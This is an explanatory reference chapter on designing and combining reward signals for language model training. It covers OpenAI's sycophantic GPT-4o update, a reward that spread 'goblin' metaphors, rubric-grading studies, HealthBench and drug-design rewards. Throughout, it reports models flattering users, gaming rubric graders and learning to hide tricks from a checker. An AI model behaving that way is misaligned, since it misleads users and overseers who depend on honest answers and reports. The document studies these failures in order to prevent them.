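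OpenAI trains its chat models on many reward signals at once. They cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published description of how models should behave), and whether users like them. OpenAI tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one model. This update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

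In an early assessment, the company said the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers, so the new reward probably also encouraged sycophancy.

A primary reward can lose influence even if its weight stays the same. *MO-GRPO* gives a formula for the correlation between a reward and the advantage. If the rewards are uncorrelated and have the same weighted spread, the primary reward's correlation is 1 when it is alone, 0.71 with one other reward, and 0.5 with three others. A team that tested three additional rewards one at a time would see 0.71 each time and miss the drop to 0.5 when all three are combined. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI didn't say that its other changes were rewards, and a change to memory probably wasn't one.

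Before launch, the model's scores on OpenAI's test sets looked fine, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the measures in such A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward came from, so a model trained to earn approval would be expected to do well on them. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the Model Spec discourages it. The company gave more weight to the test scores and A/B results than to the expert testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

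Most of the changes OpenAI promised afterwards were to its review process. Behavior problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality can now block a launch, even when the only evidence is someone's judgment and the A/B tests look good. The company also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It said less about changing the reward. A few days earlier, in a shorter statement called *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

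OpenAI did not publish the weight of any signal before or after the update, or say what the primary reward measured. It also reported no comparison run without the thumbs reward. So its explanation is an informed hypothesis, and an outsider can't tell whether the new reward was badly chosen or just weighted too heavily. The right fix depends on which it was. If people reliably approve of flattery, lowering the weight would make the model less flattering, but the reward would still encourage flattery.

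### The goblins

A year later the company traced a much sillier habit to a single auxiliary reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. The habit was even more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Their conversations produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, almost 80 times as many per response as in other conversations.

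OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a separate reward for a playful style. To find the cause, its researchers compared the scores of training outputs for the same task with and without a creature word. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for outputs with a creature word.

The company applied this reward only when the prompt included the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over to those samples, then spread further because the company reused model outputs as examples for later training. Its fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins. Conditioning a reward, as the NVIDIA team did with length, therefore controls when the policy receives it but doesn't guarantee that the behavior stays within those conditions.

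OpenAI removed the reward, filtered the training data and retired the personality in March 2026. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company had to add an instruction against goblins to its coding product. OpenAI reported no experiment that removed only this reward, but the audit is still better evidence than anything the company published about GPT-4o, because the audit compares outputs for the same task under one named reward. The explanation was published about five months after the first clear sighting, although anyone could find the quirk by searching for a word.

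### Do more rewards protect against hacking?

Using several rewards could plausibly limit the harm from a wrong one, because a policy that games one reward should lose points on the others. The tutor, for example, couldn't score well with empty sentences if a second reward checked whether it had explained anything. GPT-4o is a partial counterexample, because an added reward may have weakened the one that was protecting users, but one product failure doesn't settle whether extra rewards help.

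Early experiments used a single reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a proxy model on its labels. Pushing the proxy's score too high could lower the gold score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied two rewards together by training GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question.

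"Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF" trained a language model on each of two rewards separately. In both cases, quality rose and then fell as the reward increased. The paper calls the reward's value at peak quality its proxy point. Because the rewards were correlated, the best pair of values for the two together differed from their separate proxy points. A developer therefore can't find a safe level for each reward separately and then combine them. The paper measured quality as an average of other automatic metrics, so people's judgments could have peaked somewhere else.

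Their remedy was to stop raising each reward at its proxy point θᵢ. In one version, the policy stays as close as it can to the starting model while hitting those targets:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_i] = \theta_i \;\text{ for each } i$$

The weights are learned multipliers, as in *Safe RLHF*, and they can push a reward back down if it overshoots its target. Moskovitz and colleagues report better evaluation scores from this approach. Finding the targets is difficult, and takes either several training runs or repeated checks against the true measure during one run.

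Constrained training is still being studied, but it often uses thresholds differently. For example, *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) treats them as minimum requirements. A minimum keeps an objective from being neglected, but it doesn't stop a faulty reward from rising past the point where it is meaningful.

The strongest argument for using more rewards comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They started with an ordinary reward model, trained on people's choices between two responses, and added scores for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A shared network turns each response into a list of numbers, which one output layer converts into an overall score and another into the attribute scores. The two layers are trained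 together, but the attribute data can come from entirely different prompts than the data on people's choices.

The table gives results on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses. The training data were 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 responses whose attributes people had rated.

| Base model | Overall score, trained alone | Overall score, trained jointly | Attribute scores, trained alone | Attribute scores, trained jointly |
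|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training helped everywhere, though the 2-billion-parameter model still got only 44.1% of the hard chat comparisons right, where guessing would give 50%.

Zhang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a 2-billion-parameter policy on prompts unlike the reward models' training data, and they scored the results with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model. Joint training gave the best quality of all the methods they compared. A simpler design, which trained the two reward models separately and averaged their scores, did well in reinforcement learning. But in best-of-n selection, which draws up to 405 responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward, it did worse than the ordinary reward model with no attributes. The researchers blame the attribute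 scores, which were weak because good attribute ratings are scarce, and which made the combined reward worse than the ordinary one.

When Zhang and colleagues used only the jointly trained overall score as the reward during policy training, the results were about as good as when they also used the attribute scores. So the extra labels helped mainly by improving one reward model. That is good news for developers who can afford such labels, but it isn't evidence that adding another term to a weighted sum makes the sum harder to game.

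They offer a theorem to explain this, in which a high overall score guarantees a certain average attribute score, minus an error term. The guarantee means little unless the error term is small, since any two bounded scores satisfy some inequality of that form. The theorem also assumes that the attributes, taken together, don't conflict with people's overall preferences. That assumption may be false for the tutor's readability reward, since the preferred responses in UPO's training data were more often the harder ones to read.

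### Gaming a rubric

Having many criteria does not prevent models from gaming a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines medical and science rubrics that models game despite their having about 26 criteria per prompt. It distinguishes two causes, mistakes by the grader and gaps in the rubric.

The grader kept making the same few kinds of mistakes. In about a third of cases, it accepted an answer that met only some parts of a criterion. In another third, it gave credit for something the answer only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic. A much better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. With this grader, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

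Gaps in the rubric are harder to fix, because an accurate grader still applies a bad rubric. After medical training with the better grader, three strong models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the original model's on 78.4% when not given it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

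The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to checking that it was true or avoided something. Listing facts that belong in an answer about a headache is much easier than listing every way the answer could be misleading or long-winded. The researchers acknowledge that this explanation rests on correlations, that they trained each configuration only once, and that their judges are also language models.

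A simple partial defence is to keep changing the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drops a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All responses to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then doesn't earn a reward every time. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested this on models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers every 20 steps.

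| 8B model, stronger grader's score | Best during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria from the rubric slowed the decline but barely changed the peak. On the science questions, a developer who used the full rubric and stopped at the peak would have a much better model than one who dropped criteria and trained to the end. Finding the peak requires the stronger grader, which costs 20 times as much per token as the one used in training.

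### Scoring honesty on a separate output

A developer can also ask the model to report its own tricks, but reporting a trick has to earn more than hiding it. Suppose an answer that fools the checker earns the tutor 1 point, and admitting the trick forfeits that point but earns 0.5 for honesty. If the developer adds these rewards into one total, hiding the trick earns 1 and admitting it earns 0.5, so training favors hiding. Raising the honesty reward above 1 would reverse this, but it could also reward the tutor for using tricks in order to confess them.

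The alternative is to have the model write a second text after its answer and to score honesty only there. Because the second text can't change the reward for the answer, honesty no longer competes with that reward. The tutor keeps its point whether or not it confesses, and an honest confession earns extra. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI used this method in 2025, training models to write separate confessions with an honesty reward decoupled from task performance.

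The separation isn't complete, because both rewards still update the same network. Training the model to confess could therefore make its answers better or worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest persona in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The developer switches the adapter off while the model writes its main answer, so training the adapter can't affect that answer.

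Neither design repairs the faulty reward. The tutor would go on fooling the checker, and its developer would only learn from the confession where to look. The honesty score also needs a grader, and a policy can learn to exploit that grader's mistakes too. The method suits objectives about what a model discloses. Readability and brevity are properties of the answer itself, so a developer can't move those objectives to a second text.

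### Which errors can developers catch before training?

Some reward errors take only a few minutes to find. A developer can score a few bad responses by hand, add up a rubric's weights to see how much of the total penalises falsehoods, and compare a cheap grader with better ones on saved responses. On science answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B 5.5%, and the training runs later went wrong in the same order.

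Someone has to search for tricks that no saved response contains. *RubricArmor* (2026) automates part of this search by simulating how a policy would game a rubric and repairing the rubric before reinforcement learning starts. But the simulation can find only the tricks that the simulating model generates. OpenAI's comparison of outputs with and without goblins would have worked on saved responses before training, but nobody had a reason to search for goblins.

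Other errors appear only during training, because they depend on what the policy discovers or on how the rewards interact. The training reward doesn't help detect them. In all four main runs in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, it was highest at or just before the last checkpoint, even where the stronger models' scores had peaked long before. The paper also describes a warning sign that needs only the policy's own probabilities, not a stronger model. The policy answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the measure is the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. In every run, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the stronger models' scores.

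The errors that take longest to appear involve people's reactions over time. A thumbs-up records what somebody thought of an answer when they read it. It may take weeks to find out whether the advice was good, and OpenAI's A/B test did not measure that.

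## How much domain expertise does it take, and who supplies it?

Designing a good reward for the tutor takes four kinds of knowledge, and few people have all of them. A science teacher, for example, would give "Plants make food by magic" no credit, but she might not know that a reading-level formula gives it full marks, or how training with GRPO on such a formula would affect the tutor.

| Kind of knowledge | A question for the tutor's developer | Who is likely to help |
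|---|---|---|
| Subject | Which wrong ideas about ice do ten-year-olds already have? | a primary-school science teacher |
| Measurement | Does a low reading grade predict that a child understood? | somebody who designs school tests |
| Training | What is the easiest way for the policy to raise this score? | an engineer who has run reinforcement learning |
| Authority over trade-offs | How many correct answers may the tutor lose to become readable? | whoever answers to the parents |

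The first three rows concern matters of fact. If a teacher and an engineer disagree about whether children understand "denominator", they can ask some children. No such test can settle how many correct answers are worth giving up for readability. Someone with the authority to make that tradeoff has to decide, and a teacher doesn't gain that authority from twenty years of teaching science.

Knowledge of how training works is easy to overlook because it has little to do with the subject the model is learning. NVIDIA's researchers gave their length reward only for correct answers because they knew how a policy responds to a reward that is easy to get. A mathematics professor might not have thought to add that condition.

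### HealthBench

Medicine has the best-documented attempt to write expert knowledge as criteria. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with about 48,000 criteria in all. They gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things an answer shouldn't do. For a question about a feverish baby, a physician might give 8 points for telling the parents when to go to hospital and −6 for a wrong dose of paracetamol. GPT-4.1 then marks each criterion as met or not met.

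The physicians therefore supplied subject knowledge and also set trade-offs, since the points determine how much a missing warning counts against a clear explanation.

Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 34 criteria that OpenAI used to check HealthBench's model grader, GPT-4.1. The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases, most of which had only two graders. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree on about 65% of cases, so the observed agreement of about 78% is only about 13 points above chance. In HealthBench's own check, agreement between physicians was 55% to 75%, depending on the criterion, and agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians was in the same range. GPT-4.1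 is thus about as good a grader as another physician, which is a fairly low standard.

Replacing a few bad graders wouldn't reduce disagreement much. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The wording of the criteria explained about 1% of the variation in disagreement. The odds of a split were 2.55 times as high when a conversation was ambiguous or left out context as when the question was clear, though this still explained only about 3% of the variation. Real medical uncertainty made no difference to the odds. Developers can address the missing context by adding details such as the patient's age to the training prompts.

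Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones. This is partly because the study used the same verdicts to measure quality. The disagreement still matters for training, because GRPO often compares answers of similar quality, and its updates may therefore depend heavily on the kind of judgment physicians agree on least.

### Turning rubrics into rewards

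*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics similar to HealthBench's, but for training rather than testing. Language models wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, using a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 units and recommends starting with about 150. The rubric gives 5 points for the formula and 5 for the starting dose of 150. GPT-4o could write this rubric without working out the dose, because it could copy the dose from the reference answer. If that dose were wrong, the reward would train the policy to recommend it.

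For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the individual points with four labels and set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. Suppose a rubric has one criterion of each kind. An answer that gets the essential point right and avoids the pitfall, but leaves out the other two, scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. An answer that gets the essential point wrong and everything else right also scores 0.66. A physician might well object to that tie, but she would have to look at the weights to notice it.

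A second version avoids fixed weights by showing GPT-4o-mini the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. It did better overall, but it leaves the trade-offs between criteria to GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The second version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms on HealthBench, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's marks without a rubric. Its advantage was smaller over a model trained with a judge that saw the reference answer but no rubric. A single list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", also did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, because it missed what each question required.

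The HealthBench gain calls for some caution because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and evaluation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a policy learned to exploit the same grader's mistakes. The GPQA gain is smaller but harder to dismiss, since a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

### Do physicians write better rubrics than models?

Gunjal and colleagues also directly compared rubrics written by physicians with rubrics written by models. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others, using the physicians' rubrics for the test.

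| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference | 35.9% |

Model-written rubrics did at least as well as the physicians' rubrics when the model had a reference answer. The physicians' rubrics should have had an advantage, because the test used rubrics of the same kind. The 1.1-point lead is small and the table gives no margins of error, so the two are best treated as equal. According to the paper, even its weakest rubric method significantly beats a judge with a reference answer, but the difference in this table is 0.3 points.

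The reference answers carried expert knowledge into the model's rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show that medicine can do without experts. Without references, the score fell to 32.0%. But a better rubric writer made up much of the difference. In a related experiment with about 4,000 training prompts, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references led to a score of 34.2%, close to the 34.8% from physicians' rubrics.

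Other results also favor the view that general models can write most of the rubrics. *RubricHub* (2026) describes an automated pipeline for writing rubrics. Training on its rubrics gave a HealthBench score of 62.1, compared with 47.7 for the model-written rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*. The comparison included no expert-written rubrics, but it suggests that a careful automatic method can do much better than a careless one. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a rubric-writing model whose criteria matched experts' criteria less closely after reinforcement learning, though its rubrics predicted people's preferences almost as well as before.

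That last result is only partly reassuring, because many of the expert criteria that disappeared were plain requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. Generic qualities like accuracy replaced them. If both answers in a test pair are in Spanish, a rubric can rank them correctly without mentioning the language. The missing criterion would matter if a policy started writing in English during training.

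The opposite view, that expert knowledge is the bottleneck, also has strong evidence. *RubricBench* (2026) had two people with experience evaluating language models choose the better of two answers in 100 cases. They were right 92.0% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61.0% with rubrics written by Google's Gemini. When Gemini was the judge, its accuracy fell from 83.0% with human-written rubrics to 54.0% with its own, barely better than guessing. Since the judges stayed the same, the difference came from the rubrics.

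*RubricRAG* (2026) reports that models prompted without examples wrote rubrics that shared few words with human-written ones and matched their meaning only moderately well. Adding a few examples to the prompt improved the results modestly. Fine-tuning on human-written rubrics worked best, but it requires people to write those rubrics first.

The most direct recent test is *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-5.6-Terra edit its own answers to 105 HealthBench questions, changing each as little as possible, until it met every criterion in a model-written rubric. Then they scored the edited answer on the physicians' rubric. If the model-written rubric were a good training target, the score on the physicians' rubric should have risen.

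Editing answers to pass model-written rubrics hardly improved them on the physicians' rubric. With rubrics from Anthropic's Opus-5, the edited answers gained 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had failed. With rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B and Deepseek-V4-Flash, the gain wasn't clearly different from zero. But when answers were edited to fail the model-written rubrics, they lost 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that they had passed. Results were similar when edits addressed one criterion at a time. Fixing a failed model-written criterion gained nothing on the physicians' rubric 82% to 87% of the time.

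This evidence suggests that a model-written rubric is decent at identifying bad answers but poor at guiding improvements to good ones. Comparing the wording of the two rubrics, or their scores on a set of answers, hadn't shown this difference. However, edits that satisfied the physicians' rubric also barely raised scores on the model-written ones. The two kinds of rubric reward different improvements, and the experiment can't establish that the physicians' improvements are better. Editing an answer is also only a proxy for training on the rubric.

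Model-written rubrics matched physicians' rubrics in one study and barely helped in another, most likely because the models being improved differed in strength. The policy in *Rubrics as Rewards* had 7 billion parameters and failed most of HealthBench, so any sensible list of medical points would probably have helped it. GPT-5.6-Terra already covers the obvious points, and it may take a physician to see the ones it misses. If so, the need for experts grows as models improve.

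Experts may also matter more for listing what an answer should avoid. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their model-written rubrics, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that models write weak pitfall criteria, because anticipating common or dangerous errors often takes human intuition and experience. This gap is serious because a shortage of such criteria probably explains why a policy could raise its rubric score while its answers became less accurate.

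### Grading is cheaper than writing

Applying a rubric takes less expertise than writing one. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) compared model graders with human experts on 940 criteria. Qwen3-32B reached a kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Stronger graders improved training on medical data only slightly more. *RubricHub* reports a similar kappa of 0.74 for a 30-billion-parameter grader but only 0.58 for a 7-billion-parameter one, so a developer can choose too small a grader.

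Model grading can also be very cheap. In *Autorubric* (2026), it cost about $12 for 50 training steps on a few hundred prompts with expert-curated criteria. The 4-billion-parameter policy's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, though this was measured on the same prompts used to pick the best checkpoint. Writing criteria, however, can take a lot of expert time. If each one took a physician five minutes, HealthBench's 48,000 criteria would take 4,000 hours.

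Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tried to use far less expert time. They work at Vanguard, an investment company, and wanted to train a model that rewrites a user's question so that a search system finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The team condensed the explanations into four criteria: keep the user's intent and the important names and numbers, be specific, and be well formed. The experts also supplied the weight for each criterion. Before training, the team checked that a model applying these criteria ranked rewrites as the experts had.

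The final reward combined this rubric with an automatic score for the retrieved documents. Training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with this reward improved one retrieval measure by up to 6% and another by up to 6.7% over pass-or-fail rewards.

The method used only a hundred graded examples, but the experiment provides little evidence about financial expertise. The team tested the method on Natural Questions, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and none of the four criteria is specific to finance. Part of the gain probably came from finer grading. The combined reward gave different scores within 44% of groups of rewrites, compared with only 6.5% for the pass-or-fail reward, so GRPO had far more groups to learn from. The automatic part of the reward looks for a known answer in the retrieved text, but a company would often have no such answer for its customers' questions.

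### Chemistry at second hand

*C-MORAL* fine-tunes two 7-billion-parameter language models to modify molecules that show some promise as drugs. Each model should improve the properties in which a molecule is weak, leave the others roughly unchanged, and keep the molecule's basic structure.

Most of the chemistry in *C-MORAL* came from other people's work. An existing benchmark supplied the ten properties, which include drug-likeness, entry into the brain, liver damage and the risk of blocking hERG, a channel the heart needs for a regular beat. RDKit, a free chemistry package, calculates two of the properties, and ADMET-AI, a set of trained prediction models, estimates the rest. Each property has a threshold that counts as good enough and a margin that counts as a real change. *C-MORAL* chose ten combinations of properties from the benchmark, turned each property into a score between 0 and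 1, and combined the scores with equal weight. The paper's main text doesn't mention consulting a chemist.

Those choices still require chemical knowledge. A drug for schizophrenia has to enter the brain, while a hay-fever tablet that does so can make people drowsy, so whether more brain entry is an improvement depends on what the drug is for. Setting the hERG threshold at 0.3 requires some idea of how dangerous a predicted risk of 0.3 is and how far to trust the prediction. Equal weights mean that a risk to the heart counts as much as general drug-likeness.

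The formula for leaving good properties alone shows what a chemist might catch. If a molecule starts at value p and the margin is Δ, a new value v scores

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\alpha\,(p + \Delta - v)\right)\cdot \sigma\!\left(\alpha\,(v - p + \Delta)\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function and α sets how steeply the score falls. For hERG, Δ is 0.2. Take a molecule with a predicted risk of 0.30, just good enough to count as safe, and let α be 5/Δ, in line with the paper's scaling. If the risk stays at 0.30, the score is 0.99. If it rises to 0.50, the score is 0.50. If it falls to 0.05, the score is only 0.22. As printed, then, the formula penalises making the molecule much safer more than it penalises making it riskier. The benchmark does ask for stability, since chemists often want to change one thing at a time, but few would want to be protected from a lower risk to the heart.

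Knowing how to train models made a large difference in *C-MORAL*. One of the two models succeeded on 33.7% of molecules before reinforcement learning. GRPO with a plain average of the property values lowered the rate to 24.2%. A geometric mean, which, like a product, punishes a very low score on any property, raised it to 39.7%, and putting all the properties on a common scale raised it to 48.9%. The properties, predictors and thresholds stayed the same throughout. On unfamiliar combinations of properties, the full method raised the rate from 24.4% to 39.5%.

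All these rates depend on the programs that supplied the reward. Nobody made the molecules, and the paper acknowledges that the predictors can be wrong, so the success rate can't show whether the trained model is any better at designing drugs.

### How well do trained practitioners write rewards?

Knowing reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a good reward either. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 expert practitioners how they had designed their latest reward function, and 92% said by trial and error. They then watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students but including seven advanced undergraduates, design a reward function.

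In the task, which did not involve language, a simulated creature moved around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and the goal was to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

With only four numbers to choose, 53% of participants wrote a reward whose best strategy didn't fit the task in every layout of the grid. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best strategy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of the four states looks reasonable. Drinking earns 0.3 on most steps, while walking to the food risks getting thirsty on the way, which earns −1 per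 step. Like this participant, 83% chose their numbers by asking how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned the reward accumulated over time, which is what the algorithm maximizes.

A reward of 1 for not being hungry and 0 otherwise would have worked, and 97% of the participants chose something more complicated.

Booth and colleagues also found that how well a reward works depends on the learning algorithm. They looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that fitted at least the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This may overstate the problem, since participants tried about four rewards each and were counted if just one rejected reward did much better with just one algorithm. A larger experiment without people is more convincing. The researchers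 ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well the creature did, then changed one setting of the learning algorithm and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12.

Some of this carries over to language models. Most of the rewards described so far score a whole response once, so nothing accumulates and the drinking mistake can't occur in that form. It could easily occur in an agent that is rewarded for every useful search and learns to keep searching without ever answering. How well a reward works already depends on the algorithm in *C-MORAL*, where a plain average led to a success rate of 24.2% with GRPO and 9.5% with GDPO.

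Booth and colleagues had no group of novices, so their results can't show how much the participants' training helped. The medical, financial and chemical studies can't show this either, because none of them had novices and experts write rewards for the same language model. The closest comparison is between physicians and language models as rubric writers, but a language model trained on medical textbooks isn't really a novice.

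### Who gets to decide?

Borgohain and Mariathas report that HealthBench's team lists differences in risk tolerance among the reasons physicians disagree. Two physicians may know the same facts about chest pain and still disagree about how many healthy people an assistant should send to hospital to avoid missing one heart attack. More medical training won't resolve this disagreement, and neither physician will pay for the unnecessary visits or suffer the missed heart attack.

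In practice, whoever writes the code often decides the weights. *Rubrics as Rewards* gives avoiding a pitfall 0.9 times the weight of an essential point, and *C-MORAL* weights every property equally. This does no harm in a research paper, because no patient depends on the result, but in a product the same weights would set a policy on whose mistakes matter.

Experts can also have the relevant knowledge but little influence over decisions. Some testers were uneasy about the GPT-4o update, for example, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

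For the tutor, the teacher can estimate how many children won't follow a hard explanation, and the engineer can estimate how many fewer correct answers the model will give if she strengthens the readability reward. If the school then decides it would rather confuse twenty more children than teach one something false, the engineer has to set the weights accordingly, even if she would have chosen differently.

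## How do decision analysts and treatment planners set several objectives?

Decision analysts have long asked people how much of one objective they would give up to gain more of another. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes questioning the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Doctors went without blood if she ordered too little, and blood passed its legal limit of 21 days and was wasted if she ordered too much. She had a liberal arts degree and no scientific training. Keeney used her answers to build a function of the percentages of shortage and waste that seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well.

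Keeney thought putting preferences into numbers was the weakest part of decision analysis, but he also described a way to check the result. Two researchers questioned twenty US Air Force pilots about the safety of landing with different cloud ceilings, visibility and remaining fuel, and derived a function from each pilot's answers. They then gave each pilot forty pairs of situations, compared the pilot's choices with those the function implied, and judged the results satisfactory. The tutor's developer could run the same check by having a teacher choose the better answer in forty pairs and counting how often the weighted reward is higher for the answer she chose.

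### Before, after or in rounds

A decision maker can state preferences before anyone solves the problem, by fixing weights, targets or priorities. The analyst then computes one best solution. Most language model training works this way, though some methods delay the trade-off until after training. The drawback is that people have to decide how much of one objective to give up for another before they know which trade-offs are possible. For example, a school might say it would give up five points of correctness for readability, and never learn that giving up a sixth would have doubled the gain in readability.

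The analyst can instead compute many solutions on the Pareto front, then let the decision maker pick one. A school that can compare finished tutors can choose one without setting any weights. This approach takes a lot of computation, and a front with six objectives is hard to visualize.

The analyst and decision maker can also work in rounds. The analyst shows one solution, the decision maker says what should improve and what may get worse, and the analyst solves the problem again. They repeat this until the decision maker is satisfied, and people learn what is feasible along the way. A developer who trains a model, reads its answers and changes the weights on the objectives is following a slow version of this process.

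### Targets and strict priorities

Goal programming, which dates from 1955, replaces "as much as possible" with a target for each objective and minimises the shortfalls. Suppose the school wants 85% of answers to be correct and 65% to be readable, and can choose among the three tutors from the start of this reference.

| Tutor | Correct | Readable | Shortfall on correctness | Shortfall on readability | Total |
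|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 80% | 70% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 75% | 60% | 10 | 5 | 15 |

B wins, and A would win only if the school counted a missing point of correctness more than five times as heavily as a missing point of readability. When objectives have different units, analysts first divide each shortfall by that objective's target or range. Some analysts minimize the largest shortfall instead of the total, and B wins under that rule too.

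If the targets are too easy, the method can rate a worse option as highly as a better one. With targets of 75% and 60%, B and C both have no shortfall, so they tie even though B is better on both counts. Accepting such ties can be reasonable in language model training. Moskovitz and colleagues, for example, held each reward at a target because they didn't trust it beyond that point.

Lexicographic ordering ranks objectives by strict priority, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and then by their second. If correctness comes first, the school picks the tutor with the most correct answers, which is tutor A, and considers readability only to break ties. But a tutor D with 90.1% correct answers would beat A by one correct answer in a thousand, even if children could follow only 10% of D's correct answers.

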